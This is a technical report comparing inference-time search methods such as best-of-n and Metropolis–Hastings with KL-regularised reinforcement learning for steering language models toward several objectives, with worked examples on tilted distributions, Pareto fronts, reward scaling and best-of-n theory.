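# Inference-time search versus reinforcement learning for steering language models toward several objectives

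## Two ways to steer a language model: changing its weights or searching its outputs

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Given a prompt, it writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on everything before it. Developers steer the model by making some responses more likely and others less likely, for example to make the output more helpful, less harmful, or shorter. One way is to change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), usually with reinforcement learning. Another is to leave the weights alone, have the model produce many candidate responses, and use a score to choose which one the user sees. Researchers call this inference-time search because the extra work happens during inference, when the model answers a prompt, rather than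 during training.

In practice, reinforcement learning requires a training run and access to the weights, while search requires more computation for every answer. The two approaches are much closer mathematically, because the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models has an exact optimum that a search can also aim at without any training.

### Responses, rewards and distance from the base model

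The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol p stands for the base model, the frozen model that a search draws from. Although the model only produces the next token, p is a distribution over complete responses. The base model may well have had earlier training, for instance on examples of people following instructions.

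To steer p, developers need a number for how good a response is. Where a program can check the answer, as unit tests check code, the program supplies the number. No such program exists for helpfulness, so developers train a reward model: they usually take a language model and swap its final layer for one that outputs a single score, r(x, y). The training data are comparisons between responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of such a preference depends only on the gap between the two scores:

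P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the fit.

The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want. The raw comparisons are also noisy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained their labellers with some care. The labellers still agreed with the researchers only about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

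One more quantity is necessary, a measure of how far a steered model has moved from the base model. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered model q,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) ]

where E_q means the average over responses drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. If q always gives one response to which p assigned a probability of 0.10, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The order of the two arguments matters: KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) are generally different numbers.

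### The objective and its optimum

Suppose a developer trains a language model only to maximise average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if one response has the highest score, the best possible policy (the reinforcement-learning name for the model as a distribution over responses) gives that response every time. The paper argues that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would help, because the objective does not reward variety. Earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had already shown the problem in practice, as text grew less fluent and more repetitive.

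The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the base model. This gives the KL-regularised objective:

J(q) = E_q[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In their runs with one reward model and one starting model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the trained policy's divergence from 3.8 nats to 19.0.

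The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. First put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(q) = −β · E_q[ log( q(y | x) / ( p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The expression p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that over all responses it adds up to some number Z(x) and not to 1. Dividing by Z(x) turns it into one, the tilted distribution:

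t(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Now write Z(x) · t(y | x) in place of the denominator. Z(x) is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average, and what remains inside is a KL divergence:

J(q) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ t)

Z(x) does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals t. Its maximum is β log Z(x), and any other policy falls short of that by exactly β times its KL divergence to t. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result in this form, assuming that rewards have an upper bound and that the base model gives every response nonzero probability. Adding a constant to every score does not change t, because the constant cancels against Z(x), so a reward model's lack of a fixed zero point does not matter here.

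Dymetman also gives a toy model that lets readers work through the formula by hand. It has five possible responses, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0).

| Response | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.388 | 0.437 |
| C | 1 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.317 | 0.358 |
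| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.003 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy is right only 73% of the time because the objective penalizes divergence from the base model. A policy that gives only right answers, in the base model's proportions, gets a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.693 nats, for a total of 0.307. The unchanged base model gets 0.500, and the tilted distribution, which is the optimum, gets 0.620. The always-right policy falls short of the optimum by 0.313, which is also its KL divergence to the tilted distribution, as the identity implies. At β = 0.2 the penalty is smaller, and the same policy comes within 0.002 of the optimum.

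In every column, B is 2.2 times as likely as A. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) states the general result as a known proposition that responses with equal reward keep their base-model odds for any value of β. When rewards differ, the odds change by a factor of exp(gap/β), which is about 148 for a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.2. The tilted distribution therefore changes only what the reward measures, which is good for fluency and variety. This is less good if a flawed checker gives full marks to both honest solutions and tricks, because the exact optimum then keeps the base model's mix of the two.

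The base model also limits which responses are possible, because a response with zero probability under p has zero probability under t, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign any token a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a long sequence can still be extremely small.

### One target, two ways to approximate it

Any practical method has to approximate the tilted distribution, because computing Z(x) exactly would mean summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the sum also includes responses of every other length.

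Reinforcement learning steers a model by adjusting its weights. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model or checker scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early systems, limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each response's reward lies above or below the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this loop. It solves the tilted-distribution formula for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where the normalising constant Z(x) cancels, and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs.

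A search leaves the weights alone and approximates t for one prompt at a time. Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Metropolis–Hastings (MH) starts from one response, repeatedly proposes a changed version, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule under which the sequence of responses converges to a chosen distribution, such as t. The rule needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so Z(x) drops out. (Best-of-n has no fixed target of this kind. As n grows, it moves further from the base model.)

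Korbak and colleagues describe the relationship in Bayesian terms. The base model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence. When statisticians cannot compute a posterior, they can use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it, or sampling. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a form of variational inference, and methods that intervene while a model generates text correspond to sampling. This view is useful in practice because it separates two ways of failing. A developer can choose the wrong target, because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or approximate the right target badly. Switching between training and search addresses only the second problem.

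In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe fine-tuning as a way to amortise search, that is, to do the computation once in training and reuse the result for all later prompts. A trained model can then give a high-reward response in a single pass. A search repeats the computation for each prompt, but it can switch to a new reward without retraining. Faria and Smith (2025), who introduced an MH method called QAlign in *Sample, Don't Search*, list what they see as the drawbacks of amortising. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when the developer keeps the weights private. One set of weights has to serve all prompts, so it gives up some accuracy on each to do well on average. It also builds in a single notion of what people prefer. The point about private weights matters in practice because some searches need only sampled text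 and scores. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents that outsiders can reach only as black boxes.

The weights usually cannot represent t exactly. The shortfall identity implies that training then settles, at best, on the policy with the smallest KL(q ‖ t) among those the network can express. This direction of the divergence penalises a policy heavily for putting probability where t has almost none, but only lightly for ignoring some of the responses that t favours. Dymetman argues that with right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, a limited model therefore tends to concentrate on a few right answers, and on fewer still as β shrinks, although the tilted distribution itself keeps them all. He offers this as an explanation for why training improves reasoning models' first attempts but sometimes lowers their many-attempt success rate below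 the base model's. His own demonstration is a toy experiment, so it is less clear how much this mechanism contributes to the behaviour of large models.

A shared target leaves some questions open. Dai and Du say that their framework does not determine which of two methods works better, since the outcome also depends on architecture, statistics and the computation required. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian picture does not explain some regularities, such as the finding that reward in one large training effort grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Not all current training uses the KL-regularised objective, either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL regularisation "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models, but *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent methods for reasoning models that remove the penalty or replace it with another divergence.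 Without the penalty, every policy that gives only top-scoring responses is equally good, and training no longer targets the tilted distribution. Anyone claiming that search "matches reinforcement learning" should therefore specify which kind of reinforcement learning they mean.

### How the methods developed

Search methods for text are older than the theory that connects them to training. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applied MH to sentences, proposing single-word replacements, insertions and deletions. Its target was a language model's probability multiplied by scores for constraints such as the presence of a keyword. Two years later, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with a learned reward as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", drawing up to 512 summaries at a time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning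 on a model that answers questions using a web browser. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the starting model 68% of the time, against 58% for the version trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward model, though best-of-64 used far more computation per answer. Korbak and colleagues published their account of reinforcement learning as inference in 2022, but the KL-penalised objective had been in use for language and other sequence models since 2017.

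### Why several objectives sharpen the choice

A developer who has one fixed objective and expects many prompts has a good reason to train the model once. That reason is weaker when there are several objectives. Helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity conflict, and users want different balances among them. Each weighting gives a different reward and so a different tilted distribution, which means that a policy trained for one balance approximates the wrong target for another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes the simplest approach, in which every balance needs its own training run and its own copy of the model.

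Developers have found ways to train with less compute. They can train one expert per objective, then merge the experts' weights or mix their next-token probabilities in the proportions a user asks for. This assumes that a blend of experts behaves like a model trained for that blend. Lee and colleagues instead train a single model that takes the desired balance from its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method shifts practice toward the balances on which the model currently performs worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed for a separate run per balance, and gave the best set of trade-offs on most of their tasks. New weightings of the objectives used in training therefore don't need another run, but a developer who later adds an objective or replaces a faulty reward model has to train again.

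In a search, reweighting the objectives, adding a new one or repairing a reward model changes only how the candidates are scored. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) builds on this property, using one reward model per objective to guide a frozen model toward whatever balance the user specifies. To extend the tilted distribution to several objectives, one can multiply the base model's probability by a separate exponential factor for each reward. But Dai and Du say this product is meaningful only if its components have compatible scales, which training the reward models separately does not ensure.

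## Turning several objectives into one thing to search for

A search requires a way to compare candidate responses, and separate scores for helpfulness and safety don't provide one when one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Developers can combine the scores by multiplying the base model's probability by one exponential factor per reward. Since exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), the product is the tilted distribution for a weighted sum of the rewards. Developers can also set a minimum for one reward, or judge each response by its lowest score. These rules can lead to different choices from the same candidates.

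### The Pareto front, with four responses

Some comparisons need no rule. A response dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates. Suppose a base model has four equally likely responses to a prompt:

| Response | Helpful | Safe | Average of the two | Lower of the two | Tilted share at equal weights, β = 0.1 |
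|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 35% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 21% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 35% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 8% |

B dominates D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three form the front.

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w, C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and B always scores 0.5. A and C tie at 0.55 when w is one half, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than that. Picking the highest weighted sum therefore never returns B, although B is on the front and looks like a sensible compromise. On a plot of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum never picks a point below such a line.

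The worst-case rule, which picks the response whose lower score is highest, returns B. So does picking the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.4. With two objectives, a threshold can select any response on the front. If the minimum is set at that response's own safety score, no other response that passes can be more helpful, because it would then dominate the one on the front.

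Unlike picking the top score, sampling from the tilted distribution still returns B some of the time. At equal weights and β = 0.1, A is only exp(0.05/0.1), or 1.65, times as likely as B, so B appears about 21% of the time. Its share falls to 15% at β = 0.05 and approaches zero as β does. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, B's share at β = 0.1 is 68%.

The front of individual responses is often confused with the front of average scores. A policy that returns A half the time and C half the time averages 0.55 on both objectives, which beats B on both. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that for policies with a KL penalty, under some regularity conditions, sweeping the weights reaches every point on the front of average scores. This is consistent with the example because mixing responses fills in the dent. But a user sees one response, and half of this policy's responses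 have a safety score of 0.2.

### When each rule fits

Weights determine how much of a gain in one objective makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.4 in safety. Weighting suits objectives that people are willing to trade against each other, such as detail and brevity.

A plain sum of rewards works badly when each objective is a requirement. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that compares two responses with a reference answer on each of two properties. The first response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties. The second beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so a plain sum ranks the two responses equally, even though the second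 loses to the reference more often than not on one property.

They fix this by converting each score into the log of the probability that the response beats the reference, then adding the logs. A sum of logs is the log of a product, so the total is the log of the chance that the response is good on every property, assuming that judgements on the different properties are independent for a given response. The first response now gets a probability of 0.81 and the second about 0.45. In training runs for helpfulness and harmlessness, this sum did substantially better than the plain sum at every level of KL divergence, according to an evaluator model not used in training. In the four-response example, if the scores are probabilities of being acceptable, the products are 0.18, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.16, so B wins.

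A threshold suits an objective that has to reach some level but adds little value beyond it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that harmlessness is such an objective. A reward model gave a 7-billion-parameter model's responses scores between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged which responses were harmless. It judged more than 90% of those scoring above −12 to be harmless. Raising the score further would therefore gain little, so the search can focus on helpfulness. A threshold can be chosen from data like these by scoring a sample of responses, having people or a strong model judge them, and finding the score at which the judgements become acceptable.

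A search with a threshold may find no candidate that passes. If 5% of the base model's responses pass, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 independent draws will, so the developer needs a fallback such as a refusal. A threshold that holds only on average also lets individual responses fall below it. The formal constraint in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* is of this kind. Its exact solution is again a tilted distribution for a weighted sum, with weights just large enough for the expected scores to pass. Finding those weights exactly takes too much computation during generation, so the method estimates them with an approximate formula. In the four-response example, without a KL penalty, the most helpful mixture with an average safety of 0.4 returns A 71% of the time, whereas a filter on individual responses would never return it.

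The worst-case rule makes sense when a strength on one objective cannot make up for a weakness on another and nobody can justify a particular set of weights, for instance when each reward represents a different group of users. RMOD, a method that steers a response as the model writes it, uses this rule. Because the rule compares responses only by their lowest score, one badly calibrated reward can decide every comparison.

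Developers can also combine the rules. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies user-chosen weights to some objectives and constraints to the others.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

All of these rules depend on the units of the rewards. If harmlessness scores run from −36 to 0 and a helpfulness reward varies by a point or two, the outcome under equal weights depends almost entirely on harmlessness.

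A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero point, so its scores for a prompt can all include the same arbitrary constant. This constant does not affect how a weighted sum ranks the candidates, but it can change the result of a rule that uses a threshold or a minimum. With a threshold, for example, every response can pass on one prompt and none on the next. Wang and colleagues subtract the reference answer's score for this reason.

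A common fix is to subtract a reward's average over a dataset and divide by its standard deviation. This aligns the units overall but leaves differences between prompts in place. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, instead rank each response y against the base model's own responses z to the same prompt:

c(x, y) = P( r(x, y) > r(x, z) ) + ½ · P( r(x, y) = r(x, z) )

A value of 0.9 means the response scores higher than about 90% of what the base model would have written for that prompt. The ranking keeps the reward model's order and doesn't change if the rewards are rescaled in a way that preserves that order. If ties are negligible, the base model's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and reward, so different rewards share the common scale that the rules need.

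Balashankar and colleagues estimate the ranks from 100 samples per prompt. By their error bound, all of these estimates are within about 0.14 of the true values with 95% confidence. To check whether the correction was necessary, they scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model, and found that the relation between raw score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt. In best-of-n, the candidates can be ranked against one another, so ranking them requires no further generation.

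Ranking can also change which response a weighted sum selects. In the four-response example, the helpfulness ranks of A, B, C and D are 0.875, 0.625, 0.125 and 0.375, and for safety A and C swap places. The equal-weight averages become 0.5, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375, so the weighted sum now selects B. The front contains the same responses because ranking preserves their order on each objective, but it no longer has a dent. A claim that no weighted sum can select a given response therefore holds only for a particular scale.

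Ranks also discard absolute quality. If all of the base model's answers to a prompt are dangerous, the least dangerous one still ranks near the top. A minimum rank of 0.4 also rejects many good answers when all of them are safe. It is therefore better to use ranks for objectives that trade off against each other and to set safety thresholds on a score checked against human or model judgements.

### What trained models do when the weights change

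A trained policy, unlike a search, has its rule built into the weights, and developers have three main ways around that.

The direct way is to do one training run per weighting, but the requested weights may not produce the requested trade-off. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often maximise the easy one whatever its weight. They also found that applying GRPO to a sum of rewards can erase differences between outcomes. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's totals. Normalising each reward before adding them distinguishes these cases, and in mathematics training it raised accuracy on a competition benchmark by up to 6.3%. To stop models from favouring the easy objective, they recommend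 giving its reward only when the harder one passes a threshold.

Other ways of combining rewards in training do not reliably solve the problem. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine of them on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, nearly all the methods improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy. With the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives, though the plain weighted sum did not.

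Lu and Jiang trace part of this to a formula that applies equally to search. When a distribution is tilted slightly toward a combined score s, the average of reward r_m changes by approximately

(1/β) · Cov( r_m, s )

where the covariance is over the current model's responses. An objective falls if responses with a higher combined score tend to do worse on it. In the four-response example, weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety give safety a covariance of −0.033, so a gentle tilt makes the average response less safe. Developers can estimate this number from a batch of scored base-model responses before they search or train.

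Averaging the parameters of one expert model per objective, as in the 2023 method Rewarded Soups, requires fewer training runs. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested a similar approach for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six weightings, then tried to match models trained directly at weightings in between, either by merging the two nearest models or by using the nearest one. On average, merging missed the directly trained model's scores by 1.11 for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness, while the nearest model missed by 1.06 and 2.32. Merging was closer overall, but it fell well short on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9, and neither method reliably matched direct training. Each model was trained only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

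The third way trains one model that reads the desired balance from its prompt. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version that needs no reinforcement learning. It scores every response in a dataset, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the response. The model learns what responses with given scores look like, so a user can then ask for high scores. A second stage adds generated responses that scored near the Pareto front to the training data. To turn a user's weights into requested scores, the method asks for the maximum on any objective with at least an equal share of the weight, and for less on the others. With weights of 80% and 20% on two objectives, it requests the maximum on the first and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second. The procedure took about a tenth of the GPU hours of separate reinforcement-learning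 runs.

Its weakness is that someone has to know which scores to ask for. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, studied this with a model that generates molecules. Asking for the ideal properties worked best on average, but it did worse than reinforcement learning for 4 of 24 reward functions. Those four rewarded a high value of one property and a low value of another that usually rises with it, and the training data contained few such molecules. Their alternative blends the model's predictions for many requested property sets, weighted by reward. It accepts new reward functions without retraining, but it needs an extra pass through the model per property set for every token.

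He, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to reinforcement learning in *One Model for All*, a more direct successor. They put the user's weights in the prompt and train the model with PPO to raise the weighted reward and keep its scores close to the requested proportions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way on a single GPU.

| Approach | Policies to train | For a new weighting | For a new objective |
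|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weighting | one per weighting | another run | every run again |
| Averaging weights | one per objective | a new average | one more run |
| Conditioned model | one | a new prompt | training again |
| Search | none | rescoring the candidates | no policy training |

Every approach in the table needs a way to score a new objective, usually another reward model. The table is for a rule that remains a weighted sum. If a developer replaces the sum with a threshold or a worst-case rule, only the search can use the new rule without further training.

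### Judging multi-objective results

Researchers usually compare methods on a front plot, which has one axis per objective and one point per weighting. A method is clearly better if its points dominate the other method's points. When the two sets cross, researchers often summarise each by its hypervolume, the size of the region that its points dominate above a reference point. With the origin as the reference point, the four-response example has a hypervolume of 0.41. Removing B lowers it to 0.32, and removing D leaves it unchanged.

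Hypervolume depends on the reference point, the scale of each reward and the number of points. He et al. report an average of 12.2 for their model, against 8.0 for Rewards-in-Context, 7.9 for separate reinforcement-learning runs and 7.5 for Rewarded Soups. But they ran the separate models at only five weightings and the others at eleven, which puts the separate runs at a disadvantage. Most of the lead comes from one pair of objectives, humour and helpfulness, where their model scored 14.2 and the separate runs scored 6.8. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the scores were 10.2 and 9.0.

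Evenly spaced weights often produce outcomes that bunch in one part of the front and leave gaps elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues correct this by measuring the distances between neighbouring outcomes and choosing new weights until the outcomes are evenly spaced.

Neither a large hypervolume nor good coverage guarantees that users get the balance they request. One test is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the requested weights with the order of the results and equals 1 when they agree completely. He and colleagues measured 1.00 for their model and for separate runs, 0.98 for Rewarded Soups and 0.85 for Rewards-in-Context. The test is weak because a model whose outputs barely change can still get the order right. Tsoi and Dönmez used a more demanding test, comparing the result with a model trained directly for the requested balance.

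It also helps to check whether the objectives trade off at all. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict this from how often two objectives prefer different responses and how closely their scores correlate. On data with human ratings, correctness and helpfulness disagreed on under 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting. Concision and helpfulness disagreed on 77% of pairs and showed a clear trade-off. The prediction failed on data with GPT-4 ratings, where the scores correlated strongly but no trained model improved on both objectives. Much of that apparent conflict came from very long, repetitive outputs, and suppressing repetition during generation raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. A front plot can therefore show a conflict that comes partly from how the model generates text.

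### The argument from plural values

Because people disagree about the right balance, some researchers favor leaving the choice open until the model is in use. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), propose benchmarks that favor models that can adopt arbitrary trade-offs on request, and argue that standard alignment may reduce the range of views a model expresses. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* goes further, arguing that control has to move to deployment because retraining a large model for every set of preferences is infeasible. It also separates objectives that users may trade off, which correspond to weights, from constraints that should stay fixed, which correspond to thresholds.

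The argument supports control at inference time in general, not just search. A conditioned model also takes its objective weights from the user, and it answers in one pass. He and colleagues object that constraints imposed during generation add delay and can make the text worse if they are too strict. The case for search is stronger when the objectives themselves change, or when a limit has to hold for each response. Someone still has to decide which settings users control. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that the weight that balances helpfulness against harmlessness can also push a model toward less safe answers, and that users are offered a false choice when the two objectives they choose between rise together.

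## Best-of-n: drawing many responses and keeping the best

Best-of-n is the simplest way to search with any of these rules. It draws n independent responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, which can be a single reward, a weighted sum or the lowest of several rewards. Because the draws are independent, a server with enough capacity can generate all n at the same time.

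### The distribution it produces

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward. For a response y, let u be the probability that one fresh draw from the base model scores at most r(x, y), and v the probability that it scores strictly less. Only y itself has exactly that reward, so u − v = p(y | x). Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at most r(x, y) and at least one of them is y, which happens with probability uⁿ − vⁿ. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, factor this expression into three parts:

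P(best-of-n returns y) = p(y | x) × uⁿ⁻¹ × [ 1 + v/u + (v/u)² + … + (v/u)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

The first factor is the base model's probability. The second depends on the share of responses that score no higher than y, and it shrinks exponentially with n for a low-ranked response. The bracket corrects for drawing the same response more than once and lies between 1 and n. In free-form text, any particular response is very improbable, so v is almost equal to u, the bracket is close to n, and the expression is close to n · p(y | x) · uⁿ⁻¹.

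With n = 16, a response that scores higher than half of the base model's responses becomes about 2,000 times less likely than under the base model. One that scores higher than 90% becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one that scores higher than 99% becomes 13.8 times as likely. The likelihood stays the same for a response that scores higher than about 83%.

The formula implies that only the order of the rewards matters, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the best-of-n distribution, though it would make the tilted distribution much sharper. It also implies that no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, whatever the reward.

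### KL divergence and win rate

Treating responses as individually improbable also gives a simple expression for how far best-of-n moves from the base model. The rank u of a fresh draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-n returns the worse response with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1.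 It is much too high when the base model gives the returned response a probability well above 1/n. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already too high at n = 20. The paper also gives an estimator for such cases that needs only n and the base model's probability for the returned response. Published plots of reward against KL that use the formula can make best-of-n look worse than it is, but never better.

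The win rate is the chance that best-of-n's response scores higher than one fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. The n responses that best-of-n chooses from and the fresh draw all come from the same model, so without ties each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n's win rate is therefore n/(n + 1) without ties, and ties can only lower it.

| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
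|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

These win rates are based on the reward model's own scores. When human judges compared WebGPT's best-of-64 answers, the win rate was 68%, far below the 98.5% the formula gives. The formula therefore describes how strongly best-of-n optimises the proxy reward, but is a poor guide to how much people will like the result.

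Returns diminish quickly. The second draw raises the win rate by 17 percentage points and the seventeenth by a third of a point. For raw rewards, Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) prove in *AdaBoN* that each extra draw adds no more to the expected best reward than the one before, for any reward distribution with a finite mean. This is because a new draw helps only if it exceeds the current best, and only by the difference, while the current best never falls. Once n is large, the KL divergence rises by roughly 0.7 nats with every doubling of n.

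### How close it comes to the KL-regularised optimum

The tilted distribution gets the highest possible average reward at a given KL divergence, so it is the natural benchmark for best-of-n. How close best-of-n comes to it depends on whether the reward is a response's rank or its raw score.

Best-of-n is almost optimal when responses are scored by rank. At n = 16, its average rank is 0.941 and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.835 nats, compared with 1.833 for the tilted distribution with the same average rank. The difference is larger at n = 2, where the divergences are 0.193 and 0.173 nats. Sessa and colleagues explain the resemblance by showing that best-of-n is exactly the tilted distribution for a different reward, approximately log u, where u is the response's rank, with β = 1/(n − 1). Choosing n = 16 thus amounts to choosing β = 0.067 on that scale. Because of the logarithm,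 this reward favors avoiding bad responses over finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds 0.11.

Best-of-n can fall well short of the optimum when measured by raw scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots an example with three responses, where best-of-n stays clearly below the optimum until n is about 50. The responses have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-16 gets an average reward of 0.53 at a KL divergence of 1.64 nats from the base model, while the tilted distribution, which is optimal, gets the same average at 1.21 nats. The difference comes mainly from the middle response, which has a low reward but outranks three quarters of the draws. Best-of-16 therefore raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.43, while the tilted distribution lowers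 it to 0.13.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found the exact condition for the two distributions to coincide when responses are single draws with distinct rewards. In this report's notation, the probability that the base model's reward is at most l must equal exp((l − b) / (β(n − 1))) for l up to some maximum reward b. The raw reward is then the log of the rank, apart from scale and a constant. There is no reason to expect a real reward model to satisfy this condition for every prompt.

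Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as responses grow longer if the model draws every token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Both assumptions are strong. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the first, letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring windows. They prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, goes to zero, though the total divergence could still grow more slowly than the length. The number of draws also has to grow exponentially with the length. A budget of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens means n = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theorems help explain why best-of-n does well in experiments, but they don't guarantee anything for 16 draws of a long answer.

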